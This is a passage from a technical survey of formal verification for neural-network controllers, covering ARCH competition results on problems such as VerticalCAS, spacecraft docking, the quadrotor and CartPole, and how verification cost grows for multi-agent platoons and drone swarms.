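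Developers can tune their tools for each problem. JuliaReach's team, for example, lists a different error tolerance, polynomial order and way of splitting the initial set for nearly every benchmark. The published times leave out the work of finding settings that succeed, which could take far longer than the final run. Someone verifying a new drone would have to do that work first. In 2024, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed adding a comparison on unseen problems with no manual tuning, but the 2025 and 2026 competitions kept the known problems instead.

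In 2022 the developers ran the tools on their own machines (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022, *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*). Since 2023 each team has submitted its tool as a software package that runs on a shared server. In 2025 and 2026 this server had a 64-core processor and 995 gigabytes of memory. Running times from the same server are easier to compare, although they still depend partly on each tool's programming language. The server's published specification lists no graphics processor, so CROWN-Reach, which can use one to speed up its network analysis, may be faster on a machine that has one.

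| Year | Tools | Problems | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | CORA, JuliaReach, NNV, POLAR | 10 | Developers' own machines |
| 2023 | CORA, JuliaReach, NNV | 10 | Shared server |
| 2024 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, GoTube, JuliaReach, NNV | 12 | Shared server |
| 2025 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach, NNV | 12 | Shared server |
| 2026 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach | 12 | Shared server |

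POLAR entered in 2022 and has not taken part since, so the competition has no shared-server times for it. Its more recent figures come from its developers' own papers. NNV took part every year from 2022 to 2025 but not in 2026, so its latest competition results are a year older than those of the tools that did.

GoTube, which took part only in 2024, builds a tube around sampled trajectories and gives a statistical guarantee, rather than a proof, that the tube contains all the others. Its developers set the confidence level at 90%. GoTube verified the quadrotor in 7.9 seconds and CartPole in 39.9 seconds, both for the full initial set. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call these results impressive but add that comparing them with those of the sound tools may not be fair. The results table marks them with the same tick as a proof, so a reader who sees only the table could mistake them for proofs.

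GoTube's developers also say it can handle any number of neural network controllers in one system. None of the competition's problems could test this claim with several vehicles.

### Results for the two-vehicle problems and the quadrotor

The next table gives verdicts and times for the three problems with two vehicles and for the quadrotor. The figures for NNV come from the 2025 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, and the rest from Sasaki and colleagues. A dash means the tool has no reported result.

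| Tool | Adaptive cruise control | VerticalCAS | Spacecraft docking | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA (2026) | Verified, 3.2 s | 3 verified, 5 falsified, at most 0.2 s each | Unknown, 95 s | Verified, 33 s |
| CROWN-Reach (2026) | Verified, 2.9 s | 3 verified, 5 falsified, at most 0.4 s each | – | Verified, 3,466 s |
| JuliaReach (2026) | Verified, 0.5 s | 2 verified, 2 falsified, at most 0.02 s each | Unknown (smaller initial set verified, 7.5 s) | Unknown (smaller initial set verified, 9.5 s) |
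| immrax (2026) | Verified with continuous feedback, 0.1 s | – | – | – |
| NNV (2025) | Verified, 27 s | 3 verified, 5 falsified, at most 5.4 s each | Unknown | Unknown |

Verifying adaptive cruise control is now routine, since every tool in the table did it in under half a minute. Adaptive cruise control is also the only one of the three two-vehicle problems for which a tool has proved the full property as the organisers stated it.

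Teams differ in how they label a proof that covers only a smaller initial set. JuliaReach's 2026 entries for docking and the quadrotor have a question mark, but the times beside them match the runs in which it proved the property for a smaller set. In the 2024 report, the same two proofs have a tick and the note "small X0". The number of ticks can therefore change from year to year even when the tools have proved the same thing.

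NNV's "unknown" verdicts are less informative. The 2025 report's only explanation for them is that the method is conservative, and it gives no times, so readers can't tell whether NNV came close to a proof on the quadrotor or lost precision after a few control steps.

### VerticalCAS

In VerticalCAS, one of nine networks runs each second and scores nine possible advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend". The advisory with the highest score goes to the pilot and determines which network runs next. The pilot can usually follow an advisory with any of three accelerations. The property to check is that the aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the ten steps, whichever accelerations the pilot chooses.

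The pilot's choice of three accelerations at each of ten steps gives up to 59,049 sequences. Since some tools can't handle them all efficiently, the organisers allow two simplifications. A tool may assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always picks the one that brings the ownship closer to the intruder (the "worst" rule). CORA, CROWN-Reach and NNV analysed both rules, and JuliaReach analysed only the first. Sasaki and colleagues also treat four initial climb rates as separate cases, which makes eight cases for the two rules.

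The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending towards it. With an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, the tools verified the property under both rules. At 22.5 feet per second, they verified it under the middle rule and falsified it under the worst rule. At 25.5 and 28.5, they falsified it under both. The fastest descent leaves the controller hardly any time, because the ownship uses up the 29 feet of spare height in about one second.

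The five falsified cases show that the original property is false, because it requires safety for all four climb rates and every permitted acceleration, and each counterexample uses a permitted sequence of accelerations. The verified cases don't establish the property for all pilots even at 19.5 feet per second, because the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together in one second is not necessarily the most dangerous over ten seconds. It may trigger a different advisory earlier.

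The analysis also covers only the first ten seconds of the encounter, which starts 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. A "verified" result shows that the ownship keeps its vertical distance during those ten seconds, but does not cover the moment when the aircraft pass, 15 seconds later.

VerticalCAS combines discrete time with several networks. CORA and JuliaReach have no built-in support for this combination, so their developers wrote custom algorithms. CROWN-Reach bounds the network's scores at each step and checks that only one advisory can be chosen. This works when all the states in the set lead to the same advisory, which is more likely when the initial altitudes span only four feet. With a wider set, different states could lead to different advisories, and a tool would have to track each case separately.

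### Spacecraft docking

Docking has remained unsolved for its full initial set in every year since 2024, although it has only four state variables and the spacecraft's equations of motion are linear. The variables are the active craft's position (sx, sy) and velocity (ṡx, ṡy) relative to the passive one. For 40 seconds, the active craft must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches:

√(ṡx² + ṡy²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n·√(sx² + sy²), with n = 0.001027.

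Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear property, the only one of its kind in the competition. Most other properties limit single variables, such as an altitude or an angle, and the cruise control property limits a weighted sum of variables. A tool can check these limits directly on its computed set. For docking, it has to bound the speed and the distance, which are both square roots of sums of squares. If it bounds them separately, it must compare the highest speed in the set with the shortest distance, even if no single state has both.

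The size of the initial set probably makes this worse. The craft can start 70 metres away along both axes, a distance of 99 metres, and move at 0.28 metres per second along both. Its speed is then 0.396 metres per second, only 0.007 below the limit of 0.403, so overestimating the speed by 2% is enough to prevent a proof.

JuliaReach's result on a smaller initial set supports this explanation. Its developers kept the full range of positions but halved the range of both velocities, which lowered the highest initial speed to 0.198 metres per second and raised the margin to 0.205, about 28 times the original margin. JuliaReach then verified the full 40 seconds in 7.5 seconds of computing time. GoTube also reached a conclusive result on the speed limit only after its developers halved the radius of the initial set.

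But the property can't be the only problem, because CORA's computed set grows rapidly during the 40 seconds whatever property the user checks. The docking controller has two layers of 256 neurons, the widest in the competition apart from the unicycle's single layer of 500. Approximation error from those neurons enters the loop 40 times, and the craft's linear motion doesn't remove it.

### The quadrotor

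The quadrotor is the competition problem closest to a single drone in a swarm. Its network runs ten times a second for five seconds and has to bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there. The positions and velocities have a range of starting values, but the other six variables, for the drone's angles and rotation rates, start at exactly zero, so the proof covers only a drone that starts level and not rotating. The equations don't include wind or sensor error.

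Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that in 2025 CORA verified the quadrotor in 30 seconds and CROWN-Reach verified it in 3,485 seconds. CROWN-Reach took longer because it divided the initial set into 1,024 parts, which it analysed in parallel. It split each of the three positions into eight intervals and one of the velocities into two. JuliaReach and NNV did not prove the property for the full initial set.

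On the double pendulum's "less robust" controller, CORA returned "unknown" in both 2025 and 2026, while CROWN-Reach verified it in about 67 seconds with 225 parts. The results above therefore don't show that CORA is more precise in general. The double pendulum has a third as many state variables as the quadrotor, so based on dimension alone, we would expect CORA to handle it more easily.

CORA's time on the same quadrotor problem and hardware fell from 215 seconds in 2024 to 30 seconds in 2025. Its developers had tuned its parameters for all the benchmarks in between, which probably explains much of the difference. CROWN-Reach's time hardly changed over the three competitions from 2024 to 2026.

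### CartPole

Most tools fail on CartPole, probably partly because it has 500 control steps, ten times as many as the quadrotor. The property is also unusually strict. After eight seconds, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all be within 0.001 of zero and stay there for two more.

In CartPole, the position and the angle can each start anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, and by the 400th control step the computed set has to be a hundred times narrower in both. For the quadrotor, the altitude range only has to narrow from 0.8 to 0.12. A small error that builds up over hundreds of steps might not matter on the quadrotor but would be enough to prevent a proof on CartPole.

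CORA is the only sound tool with a CartPole proof, which took 227 seconds in 2026 for a reduced set of initial states. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" after about six seconds, and NNV also returned "unknown" in 2025. JuliaReach and immrax have no reported result.

### Progress since 2019

The first competition had five problems and three tools, and each tool verified fewer than two problems on average. By 2021 there were seven problems. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reported that results in 2022 were far better than in any earlier year, and that in 2023 two of the three tools could verify more cases than the year before.

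Verdicts have since improved more slowly. Among returning tools, only CORA verified an additional case in 2025, the standard navigation controller. The 2026 verdicts were essentially the same. With only two cases still open, the tools had little room to improve, so the slowdown may partly reflect the choice of problems.

The main change in 2026 was that JuliaReach became faster. Its time on the "less robust" double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14, and on one of the cart-on-a-spring controllers from 232 seconds to 66. Part of this gain recovers speed lost when changes to the Julia compiler slowed the old code. The same double-pendulum proof took 25 minutes in 2024, so the improvement over two years is less than twofold.

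Results from different years are not always comparable, because some problems changed but kept the same name. The organisers made three problems harder in 2024. The single pendulum's initial angle ranged from 1.0 to 1.2 in 2023 but only from 1.0 to 1.175 in 2026, so a 2026 proof does not cover all the starting states in the 2023 version.

Sasaki and colleagues write that scalability problems remain in the analysis of both the networks and the physical systems, and that the repeated interaction between the two may be the cause. The results fit this explanation. Docking and CartPole have small state spaces, yet both remain unsolved when the network and the physical system act on each other for tens or hundreds of steps. For future competitions, they call for larger networks, richer physical models and more demanding properties, but not for problems with several neural-controlled agents.

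## Why each added agent raises the cost

No problem in the ARCH competition has two neural-controlled agents, so its results can't show how much longer verification takes with a second one. Gates and colleagues measured analysis times for platoons of one to five vehicles, in which each vehicle follows the one ahead. They analysed the platoons both as a stacked system and by decomposition. With five vehicles, the stacked analysis took more than 11 hours and the decomposed one took 21 seconds.

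### The platoon

Each vehicle has three state variables: its velocity, its acceleration, and its distance error, which is the difference between its actual and desired distance from the vehicle ahead. Its network has two hidden layers of 15 neurons. The inputs are the distance error and the differences in velocity and acceleration between the vehicle and the one ahead. The first vehicle follows an imaginary one that drives at a reference speed.

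Unlike in the competition's adaptive cruise control problem, every vehicle here is neural-controlled, but no vehicle reacts to any behind it.

The model is linear and moves in steps of 0.1 seconds:

xᵢ(k+1) = A·xᵢ(k) + A′·xᵢ₋₁(k) + B·uᵢ(k),

where xᵢ is the state of vehicle i and uᵢ is its network's output, clipped to between −5 and 5. Gates and colleagues obtain this form by holding the state of the vehicle ahead constant during each step. This is slightly inaccurate, but it means that each vehicle's next state depends on only one other vehicle. The results apply to the sampled instants and not to the motion between them.

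### One step of the decomposed analysis

The method keeps a box for each vehicle, which is a lower and an upper limit for each of its three state variables. A control step then has four parts:

1. Join the box of vehicle i to the box of its neighbour, vehicle i − 1. This gives six ranges.
2. Describe the network by quadratic inequalities that relate each neuron's input to its output.
3. For each of the six faces of vehicle i's next box, solve one optimisation problem that finds the tightest limit these inequalities can prove.
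4. Form the new box from the six limits, and begin the next step when every vehicle has one.

The inequalities come from Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, who developed the method for a single system. For a ReLU with input x and output y, three conditions describe the function exactly: y ≥ x, y ≥ 0 and y² = xy. The last one forces y to equal either 0 or x. Hu and colleagues add a condition for each pair of neurons i and j,

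(yⱼ − yᵢ)² ≤ (yⱼ − yᵢ)(xⱼ − xᵢ),

which means that the neuron with the larger input never has the smaller output, and that the outputs never differ by more than the inputs do.

The solver gives each condition a weight, adds the weighted conditions, and searches for the weights that give the lowest provable limit on the next state. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix built from the unknown weights must have no positive eigenvalue. The limit is always valid, but it can be looser than necessary because the weighted sum contains less information than the separate conditions.

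### Measured times

The times in this table come from Gates and colleagues, and the ratios are calculated from them.

| Vehicles | Stacked (s) | Decomposed (s) | Stacked ÷ decomposed | Stacked time ÷ time with one vehicle fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.01 | 3.85 | 1.04 | – |
| 2 | 75.39 | 7.04 | 10.7 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 562.94 | 11.60 | 48.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 3,636.62 | 14.17 | 257 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 41,025.05 | 20.82 | 1,970 | 11.3 |

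The decomposed analysis takes about four seconds per vehicle at every vehicle count tested. Each added vehicle makes the stacked analysis take at least six times as long, and with five vehicles it takes about 10,000 times as long as with one. Gates and colleagues do not state what hardware they used or how many control steps the times cover, so the ratios are more informative than the times.

The difference comes mainly from the size of each semidefinite program, because the number of programs is probably the same. Five vehicles have 15 state variables, and a box around them has 30 faces, whether one analysis handles all 30 or five analyses handle six each. (Gates and colleagues don't say whether their stacked analysis also used boxes.)

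Hu and colleagues' formula gives the matrix one row for each state variable and each neuron, two for each control input and one for a constant. A decomposed program has 39 rows regardless of the platoon's length. A stacked program has 35M + 1 rows for M vehicles, not counting the imaginary leader, so it grows from 36 rows for one vehicle to 176 for five.

The number of unknown weights grows faster than the matrix. One vehicle has 32 ReLU units, including two that clip the output, which form 496 pairs. Five vehicles have 160 units and 12,720 pairs, most of which join neurons in different vehicles. The number of unknowns grows roughly with M², where M is the number of vehicles, and a general-purpose solver's running time can grow with the cube of the number of unknowns. The time for one program could therefore grow with the sixth power of M.

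That would be a factor of about 15,600 from one vehicle to five, and the number of programs also grows fivefold. The measured factor of about 10,000 is lower, but the fifth vehicle alone added more time than this estimate predicts. Five measurements are too few to tell a steep polynomial from an exponential, so extrapolating to ten or twenty vehicles would be unwise.

The ratio of 1,970 also depends on the baseline. *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (2022) identifies the matrix constraint as the main bottleneck in a related method for networks alone, and reduces the computation by using the zeros in the matrix. A stacked analysis that did the same might be much faster. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) replaces the semidefinite program with a linear one, which Gates and colleagues describe as faster but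 less tight. The table therefore shows how one method scales, and the computation for other stacked methods could grow more slowly.

### Nine vehicles for half a second

The largest platoon that Gates and colleagues analysed had nine vehicles, with 27 state variables and 270 neurons in total. They computed reachable sets for five control steps, or half a second. Each vehicle started with a distance error between −0.1 and 0.1, a velocity between 19.95 and 20.05 and an acceleration between −0.01 and 0.01, and the reference speed dropped by 2. They report the reachable sets, which could be used to check a safety property, but they don't report whether the platoon satisfies one.

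Half a second is too short for a change at the first vehicle to affect the ninth. In this model, a change at one vehicle reaches the next vehicle back one step later, so after five steps the ninth vehicle's state can depend only on the starting states of vehicles four to nine. The drop in reference speed gets only as far as the fifth vehicle. The analysis covers nine agents, but at most six of them affect any one result. Analyzing 90 more vehicles at the back would take more computing time but wouldn't make the problem harder in any other way.

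Gates and colleagues also let the matrices A and B vary by 1% to allow for an imperfect model. Each semidefinite program then has four matrix constraints instead of one, because each combination of extreme values needs its own, and the computed sets get larger.

The second example is a power network with four generating areas, in which controllers must keep the frequency steady when demand changes. Each area has four state variables. The areas form a line, and adjacent areas affect each other in both directions, so the two in the middle have two neighbours each. Each area has a separate neural network for each neighbour, with two hidden layers of 10 neurons.

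This example is closer to a swarm than the platoon is, because an error in one area's box can spread to its neighbours and come back. But the analysis lasts only three steps, just long enough for a change at one end to reach the other. The initial set is also narrow, extending at most 0.001 either side of zero in any variable. The example shows that decomposition works with two-way coupling, but not how the error would grow over a longer horizon.

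### Relations between agents that boxes lose

Decomposition can lose precision, because separate boxes don't record how the agents' states are related.

In a simple example, two drones on a line each start somewhere between −1 and 1, and at each step both move to the midpoint between them. After one step they are in the same place. A decomposed analysis, which tracks each drone's range separately, finds that each drone is still between −1 and 1, since the midpoint can be anywhere in that range. Based on these ranges alone, the drones could be 2 apart. The next step starts from the same ranges and gives the same result, so the analysis can never prove that the drones come within 0.5 of each other, although they always do so in one step.

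A stacked analysis can avoid this if its sets record relations between variables, as zonotopes and Taylor models do. After one step, it would show that the two positions are equal. Stacking doesn't help if the tool draws a box around the combined state, because the box loses that relation.

This matters for Gates and colleagues' claim that their method gives the same bounds as the stacked one. If their stacked analysis also used boxes, both methods discarded the same relations at every step, and we would expect their bounds to agree. That agreement would show that dividing up the calculation doesn't loosen the bounds further once the sets are boxes, but not that boxes are good enough. The published comparison also stops at five vehicles, so there is no stacked result to compare with the nine-vehicle sets.

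The platoon model avoids part of the problem by using the distance error as a state variable, so the analysis bounds the gap directly instead of subtracting one vehicle's position range from another's. This works well when each vehicle has one gap that matters. A swarm of ten drones has 45 pairwise distances, and a model that included them all would no longer be small.

Overlapping boxes can also cause false alarms. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) flew eight drones. Each drone computed a box around its possible motion, broadcast it and checked it against the others' boxes. In one comparison of the same two drones in the same states, their boxes overlapped when the drones had 0.001 seconds to compute them, but not when they had 0.05 seconds. The drones had no neural controllers, and the boxes came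 from a simple projection of their current motion.

Researchers studied this trade-off before anyone applied it to neural controllers. Decomposition can be exact when the parts are independent or "self-contained", meaning roughly that nothing outside a part affects its motion. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) gives the example of a quadcopter with ten state variables, analysed on a grid with N points per variable. Dividing it into parts with four, four and two variables reduces the work from the order of N¹⁰ to N⁴ + N⁴ + N². With 20 points per variable, the total number of grid points falls from about ten trillion to 320,400.

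*Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) reports large savings of this kind with no loss of optimality, though disturbances sometimes make the result slightly conservative. But *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (2018) calls self-containment a strong assumption and finds that some error is unavoidable for linear systems in general. Drones that react to each other are not individually self-contained. Even in the platoon, only the first vehicle is self-contained, because each of the others depends on the one ahead.

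An analyst could also choose something in between, such as analysing drones in groups of three. The method in *Guaranteed-Safe Approximate Reachability via State Dependency-Based Decomposition* (2019) lets the user limit the size of the parts a system is divided into. Larger parts give more accurate sets but take longer to compute. There is generally no automatic way to find the best way to divide a system, according to *Reachability analysis of linear hybrid systems via block decomposition* (2019).

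### More neighbours, and neighbours that change

Each vehicle in the platoon has one neighbour, the fewest possible. Adding neighbours makes each decomposed program larger, and how much larger depends on how the controller uses them.

Gates and colleagues give each vehicle a separate network for each neighbour and add up the outputs. With q neighbours and networks like those in the platoon, a program has 33q + 6 rows. Five neighbours give 171 rows, almost as many as the 176 in the five-vehicle stacked analysis. The stacked times suggest that one vehicle's six faces would take about 2.3 hours at that size, compared with roughly four seconds for a vehicle in the platoon. If all agents are neighbours of one another, each program includes the whole swarm and decomposition no longer reduces its size.

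The program grows much more slowly if one network of fixed size takes all the neighbours' states. With 30 neurons in total, five neighbours give 51 rows. A drone's policy would probably work more like this single network, but it is also likely to need more than 30 neurons. The competition's quadrotor network has 192 neurons, and a single program for a network of that size would have more rows than the five-vehicle stacked program. The quadrotor's equations are also nonlinear, and the method applies only to linear ones.

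Gates and colleagues' method uses a fixed list of neighbours. Many swarm controllers instead respond to whichever drones are nearest or within a certain range. If a drone in a group of eight responds to its three nearest neighbours, there are 35 possible lists. When the boxes are too wide to determine which drones are nearest, the analysis has to cover every list that could apply. It could analyse each list separately and draw a box around all the results, which adds cases, or treat every other drone as a neighbour, which makes each program larger. Either could also loosen the bounds.

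We can infer little about such a swarm from the reported agreement with the stacked method, because in both examples each agent has at most two neighbours and its list of neighbours is fixed. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) allows neighbourhoods to depend on the state, but it proves safety with learned certificate functions instead of reachable sets.

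### A worked estimate of splitting

Splitting the initial set is another reason stacking takes more computation. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 subsets of that set to verify the competition's quadrotor. The calculation below extrapolates to several such drones, but nobody has run these cases.

If each drone's range of starting states has to be split into 1,024 pieces, a stacked system of two drones has 1,024² = 1,048,576 combinations, because each piece for the first drone must be paired with each piece for the second. A third drone raises this to 1,024³, or about 1.07 billion.

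CROWN-Reach took 3,466 seconds to analyse one drone, an average of about 3.4 seconds per subset with many subsets running in parallel. At the same rate, two drones would take 41 days and three would take 115 years. These estimates assume that a subset takes no longer to analyse with two or three drones than with one. That is optimistic, because the number of state variables rises from 12 to 24 with two drones and 36 with three.

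The estimate could also be too high because a tool might split only the variables that matter most, or use coarser pieces when the drones are far apart. It also depends on the tool. CORA verified the same quadrotor much faster, and Sasaki and colleagues mention no splitting for that result. But even a tool that doesn't split has to handle longer formulas as variables are added. A degree-4 polynomial can have up to 1,820 terms with 12 variables, 20,475 with 24, and 91,390 with 36.

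Decomposition would need 1,024 pieces per drone, or 3,072 for three, as long as each drone's analysis can use the full ranges of its neighbours. If those ranges are too wide for a proof, the analyst has to split them too, and a drone with one neighbour again requires about a million combinations.

### Checking drones in pairs

A collision involves two drones, so an analyst can check each pair separately. M drones form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, a number that grows much more slowly than 1,024ᴹ.

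The reduction is larger if the analysis uses relative coordinates, which give the position of one drone measured from the other. A pair of drones then has three position variables instead of six. The difference between two positions has a range twice as wide as either position, so it needs 16 intervals instead of the eight CROWN-Reach used. If one velocity of each drone is still split in two, a pair needs 16³ × 2 × 2 = 16,384 subsets, which is 64 times fewer than in absolute coordinates.

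| Drones | Stacked subsets | Pairs | Subsets for all pairs, in relative coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 1 million | 1 | 16,384 |
| 3 | About 1 billion | 3 | 49,152 |
| 10 | About 10³⁰ | 45 | 737,280 |
| 100 | About 10³⁰¹ | 4,950 | About 81 million |

These figures also come from arithmetic, and they apply only if neither the drones' equations nor their networks depend on absolute position. The competition's quadrotor doesn't meet this condition vertically, because its network steers it to a fixed altitude. If all the drones are identical, analyzing one pair in every relative position that can occur might be enough to cover all pairs.

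Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024), in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, use relative positions in this way. They work backwards from a collision to compute a set containing every relative position from which the two networks would cause a collision at the next step. If that set lies entirely inside the collision region, two agents that are not already colliding can't collide one step later. The same argument applies to each later step, so the proof has no time limit.

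They chose to work backwards because forward sets did badly on a simple case, in which one agent has to pass a stationary one. The moving agent can go round either side, and any convex set (one with no gaps or dents) that contains both routes also contains the space between them, where the stationary agent is. The forward analysis therefore couldn't rule out a collision, even though none occurred in the simulated runs. Adding an agent can make the result less precise in this way even when it adds little computing time.

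For systems of up to ten agents, Dong and colleagues' method took 200 to 320 seconds per pair. Ten agents form 45 pairs, which would take 2.5 to 4 hours one after another. The pairs can also be run in parallel, which would take less time. By contrast, Dong and colleagues say that a single optimisation problem covering all the agents becomes intractable as the number of dimensions grows.

Proofs about pairs of drones cover the whole swarm only if they account for the other drones. Suppose drone A swerves to avoid drone C and hits drone B. An analysis of A and B alone would miss this collision if it assumed that C wasn't there. Dong and colleagues' proof avoids this gap by requiring each pair's result to hold for every permitted state of the whole system. So when A's network responds to C, the analysis of A and B must cover every permitted position of C. Each added drone leaves more inputs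 uncertain, and the analysis includes arrangements the swarm might never reach, so a pair that is safe in practice can still fail the check.

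## The largest published proofs with several neural-controlled agents

Outside the ARCH competition, a few groups have analysed closed loops with more than one neural-controlled agent. Dong and colleagues applied their pairwise analysis to ten agents, the most in any study below, but they report only computing times for those ten, not a proof that the agents avoid each other. Only one result below proves that two moving vehicles, each steered by its own network, will not collide, and it covers a single control step.

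*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) checked seven drones on a grid after replacing their networks with decision trees. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) checked four agents without replacing their networks. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) analysed a platoon of 50 vehicles in which only the leader has a network. The two tables give the largest case from each study, along with Dong and colleagues' two-agent case and Gates and colleagues' nine-vehicle platoon. The tables are not a complete survey.

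| Study | Vehicles | Neural-controlled agents | State dimensions | Hidden neurons per agent | Control steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, ten agents | 10 | 10 | Not stated | 40 (2 × 20) | 1 |
| Dong and colleagues, two agents | 2 | 2 | 8 | Not stated | 1 (sets computed for up to 5) |
| Gates and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 27 | 30 (2 × 15) | 5 |
| Farooq and Iqbal | 7 | 7 | Whole-number variables on a 20 × 20 grid | None in the model (decision trees) | 200 |
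| Hosseini and colleagues | 4 | 4 | At least 8, plus 64 for network memory | 16 (2 × 8) | Up to 18 |
| Jafarpour and colleagues | 50 | 1 | 200 | 200 (2 × 100), leader only | Continuous feedback for 1.5 s |

| Study | Coupling | Vehicle model | Initial set | Computing time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, ten agents | Each network receives every agent's state | Linear | Every permitted state | Up to 322 s per pair | No collision-free verdict |
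| Dong and colleagues, two agents | Each network receives both agents' states | Linear | Every permitted state | 11 s | Not verified; one-step proof for some starts |
| Gates and colleagues | Each vehicle follows the one ahead | Linear | Distance error ±0.1, speed ±0.05, acceleration ±0.01 | About 4 s per vehicle, measured for up to five | Reachable sets only |
| Farooq and Iqbal | Messages and positions, in both directions | Moves between grid cells | Random cells | 3 h 46 min | Trees met all five safety thresholds |
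| Hosseini and colleagues | Each network receives every agent's position | Piecewise linear | Positions between −1 and 1 | Limit of 10,000 s per case | One property true, one false |
| Jafarpour and colleagues | Each follower tracks the vehicle ahead | Nonlinear | Positions 0.05 wide, velocities exact | 2.4 s or 46 s, depending on the method | Reachable sets only |

### Ten agents, analysed in pairs

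Dong and colleagues work backwards from a collision, one pair of agents at a time. They write the two networks and the vehicles' equations of motion as linear constraints, which they use to bound the relative positions that lead to a collision at the next step. They compute how far those positions extend in each of several directions, and these limits form a polygon that encloses the positions. For two agents with a radius of 0.5, the collision region is a square that extends 1 unit either side of the first agent along both axes, and the pair is verified if the polygon lies inside the square.

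A ReLU isn't linear, so each undecided neuron needs an extra variable δ that equals either 0 or 1. For the earlier example of a neuron with an input between −1 and 2, the constraints could be

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ 2δ, y ≤ x + 1 − δ.

These constraints force the output to be 0 when δ = 0 and to equal the input when δ = 1, so they allow only input-output pairs that the neuron can produce. As with exact splitting, the worst-case number of combinations doubles with every undecided neuron, and two networks with 40 neurons each can have 80 undecided neurons. A solver can usually rule out most combinations without trying each one.

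Dong and colleagues tested the method on two agents with networks trained to imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, a conventional collision avoidance algorithm. The networks were trained on a million examples and copied the algorithm closely, but the polygon still extended outside the square, so the method couldn't verify the pair. The problem arose mainly when the second agent was to the lower right of the first, which makes sense because the second agent's goal was to the upper left of the first agent's goal. Simulations confirmed that some starting positions lead to a collision at the next step.

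If a pair fails the general check, a small linear program can still use the agents' approximate positions to test whether they could be inside the polygon. The program doesn't involve the networks and takes about 1.4 milliseconds. In one example, it produced the one-step proof mentioned above, showing that the two agents could not collide at the next step from any position in a small set. The proof covers only sampled instants. In this model each agent can move one unit per step along each axis, so a pair could cut across a corner of the collision square between steps without the method detecting it.

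The method did produce a proof with no time limit for the case described above, in which only one of the two agents moves, passing the other. The proof assumes that the agents stay inside the region the optimisation covered.

In their test with up to ten agents, Dong and colleagues used networks that steer by a fixed pattern of directions. They did not train the agents to avoid each other, so there is little reason to expect a collision-free result, and their plot for ten agents shows unsafe regions. They write that they "verify" these systems, by which they mean that they ran the analysis, whatever the result.

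The method scales well with the number of agents because it checks them in pairs and their dynamics are linear. Checking a pair took 322 seconds with ten agents, only 1.6 times as long as with two. Network size seems to matter more, since checking the pair that imitated Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles took only 11 seconds, and Dong and colleagues describe the networks in the ten-agent test as larger. The two tests also used different policies, so size may not explain the whole difference.

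### Seven drones, with decision trees instead of networks

Farooq and Iqbal studied drones that cooperate to capture three fixed targets on a 20-by-20 grid. At each of up to 200 steps, a drone stays where it is or moves one cell, and it sends one of 128 possible messages to drones within a distance of 8. Each drone's network responds to the messages it receives, so the drones influence one another. Of the studies in the tables, this one comes closest to a swarm in how the agents interact.

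The networks themselves are not part of the verified model. The analysis has four stages:

1. Run the trained networks for 1,000 episodes and record 100,000 decisions. Describe each situation with 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target.
2. Train a decision tree for each drone to predict its network's choices. A decision tree reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a typical tree here has about 1,800 of them.
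3. Convert the trees into a Markov chain, a model in which the current state determines the probability of each next state.
4. For each pair of drones, use PRISM, a program for analysing such models, to compute the probability of a collision. Add up the probabilities for all pairs.

Adding the pairs' collision probabilities gives an upper limit on the chance that any pair collides. For seven drones, the 21 pairs gave a total of 0.41%, below the 1% threshold. The analysis took 3 hours 46 minutes on a desktop computer, compared with 52 minutes for five drones and 18 minutes for three. That is about 11 minutes per pair with seven drones and 6 minutes with three, so most of the increase in time comes from the number of pairs.

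A "verified" property in this study is a statement about probability. With five drones, the trees met 16 of the 18 thresholds that Farooq and Iqbal set, including all five for safety. The collision threshold allows collisions in up to 1% of episodes, and the computed figure was 0.3%. When they simulated the original networks, collisions occurred in 0.2% of episodes. Since these networks sometimes cause collisions, no sound tool could prove that they always avoid them.

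The link from the trees back to the networks is also weak. The trees for five drones agree with the networks on 97.9% of decisions. Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case bound in which the networks' collision probability is at most

p̂ + H·ε,

where p̂ is the probability computed for the trees, H is the number of steps and ε is the share of decisions on which they disagree. This gives 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, which says nothing because a probability can't be greater than 1. For the bound to stay under the 1% threshold, the trees would have to match the networks on about 99.997% of decisions. Farooq and Iqbal say that the bound is too loose to use and rely on the simulations instead.

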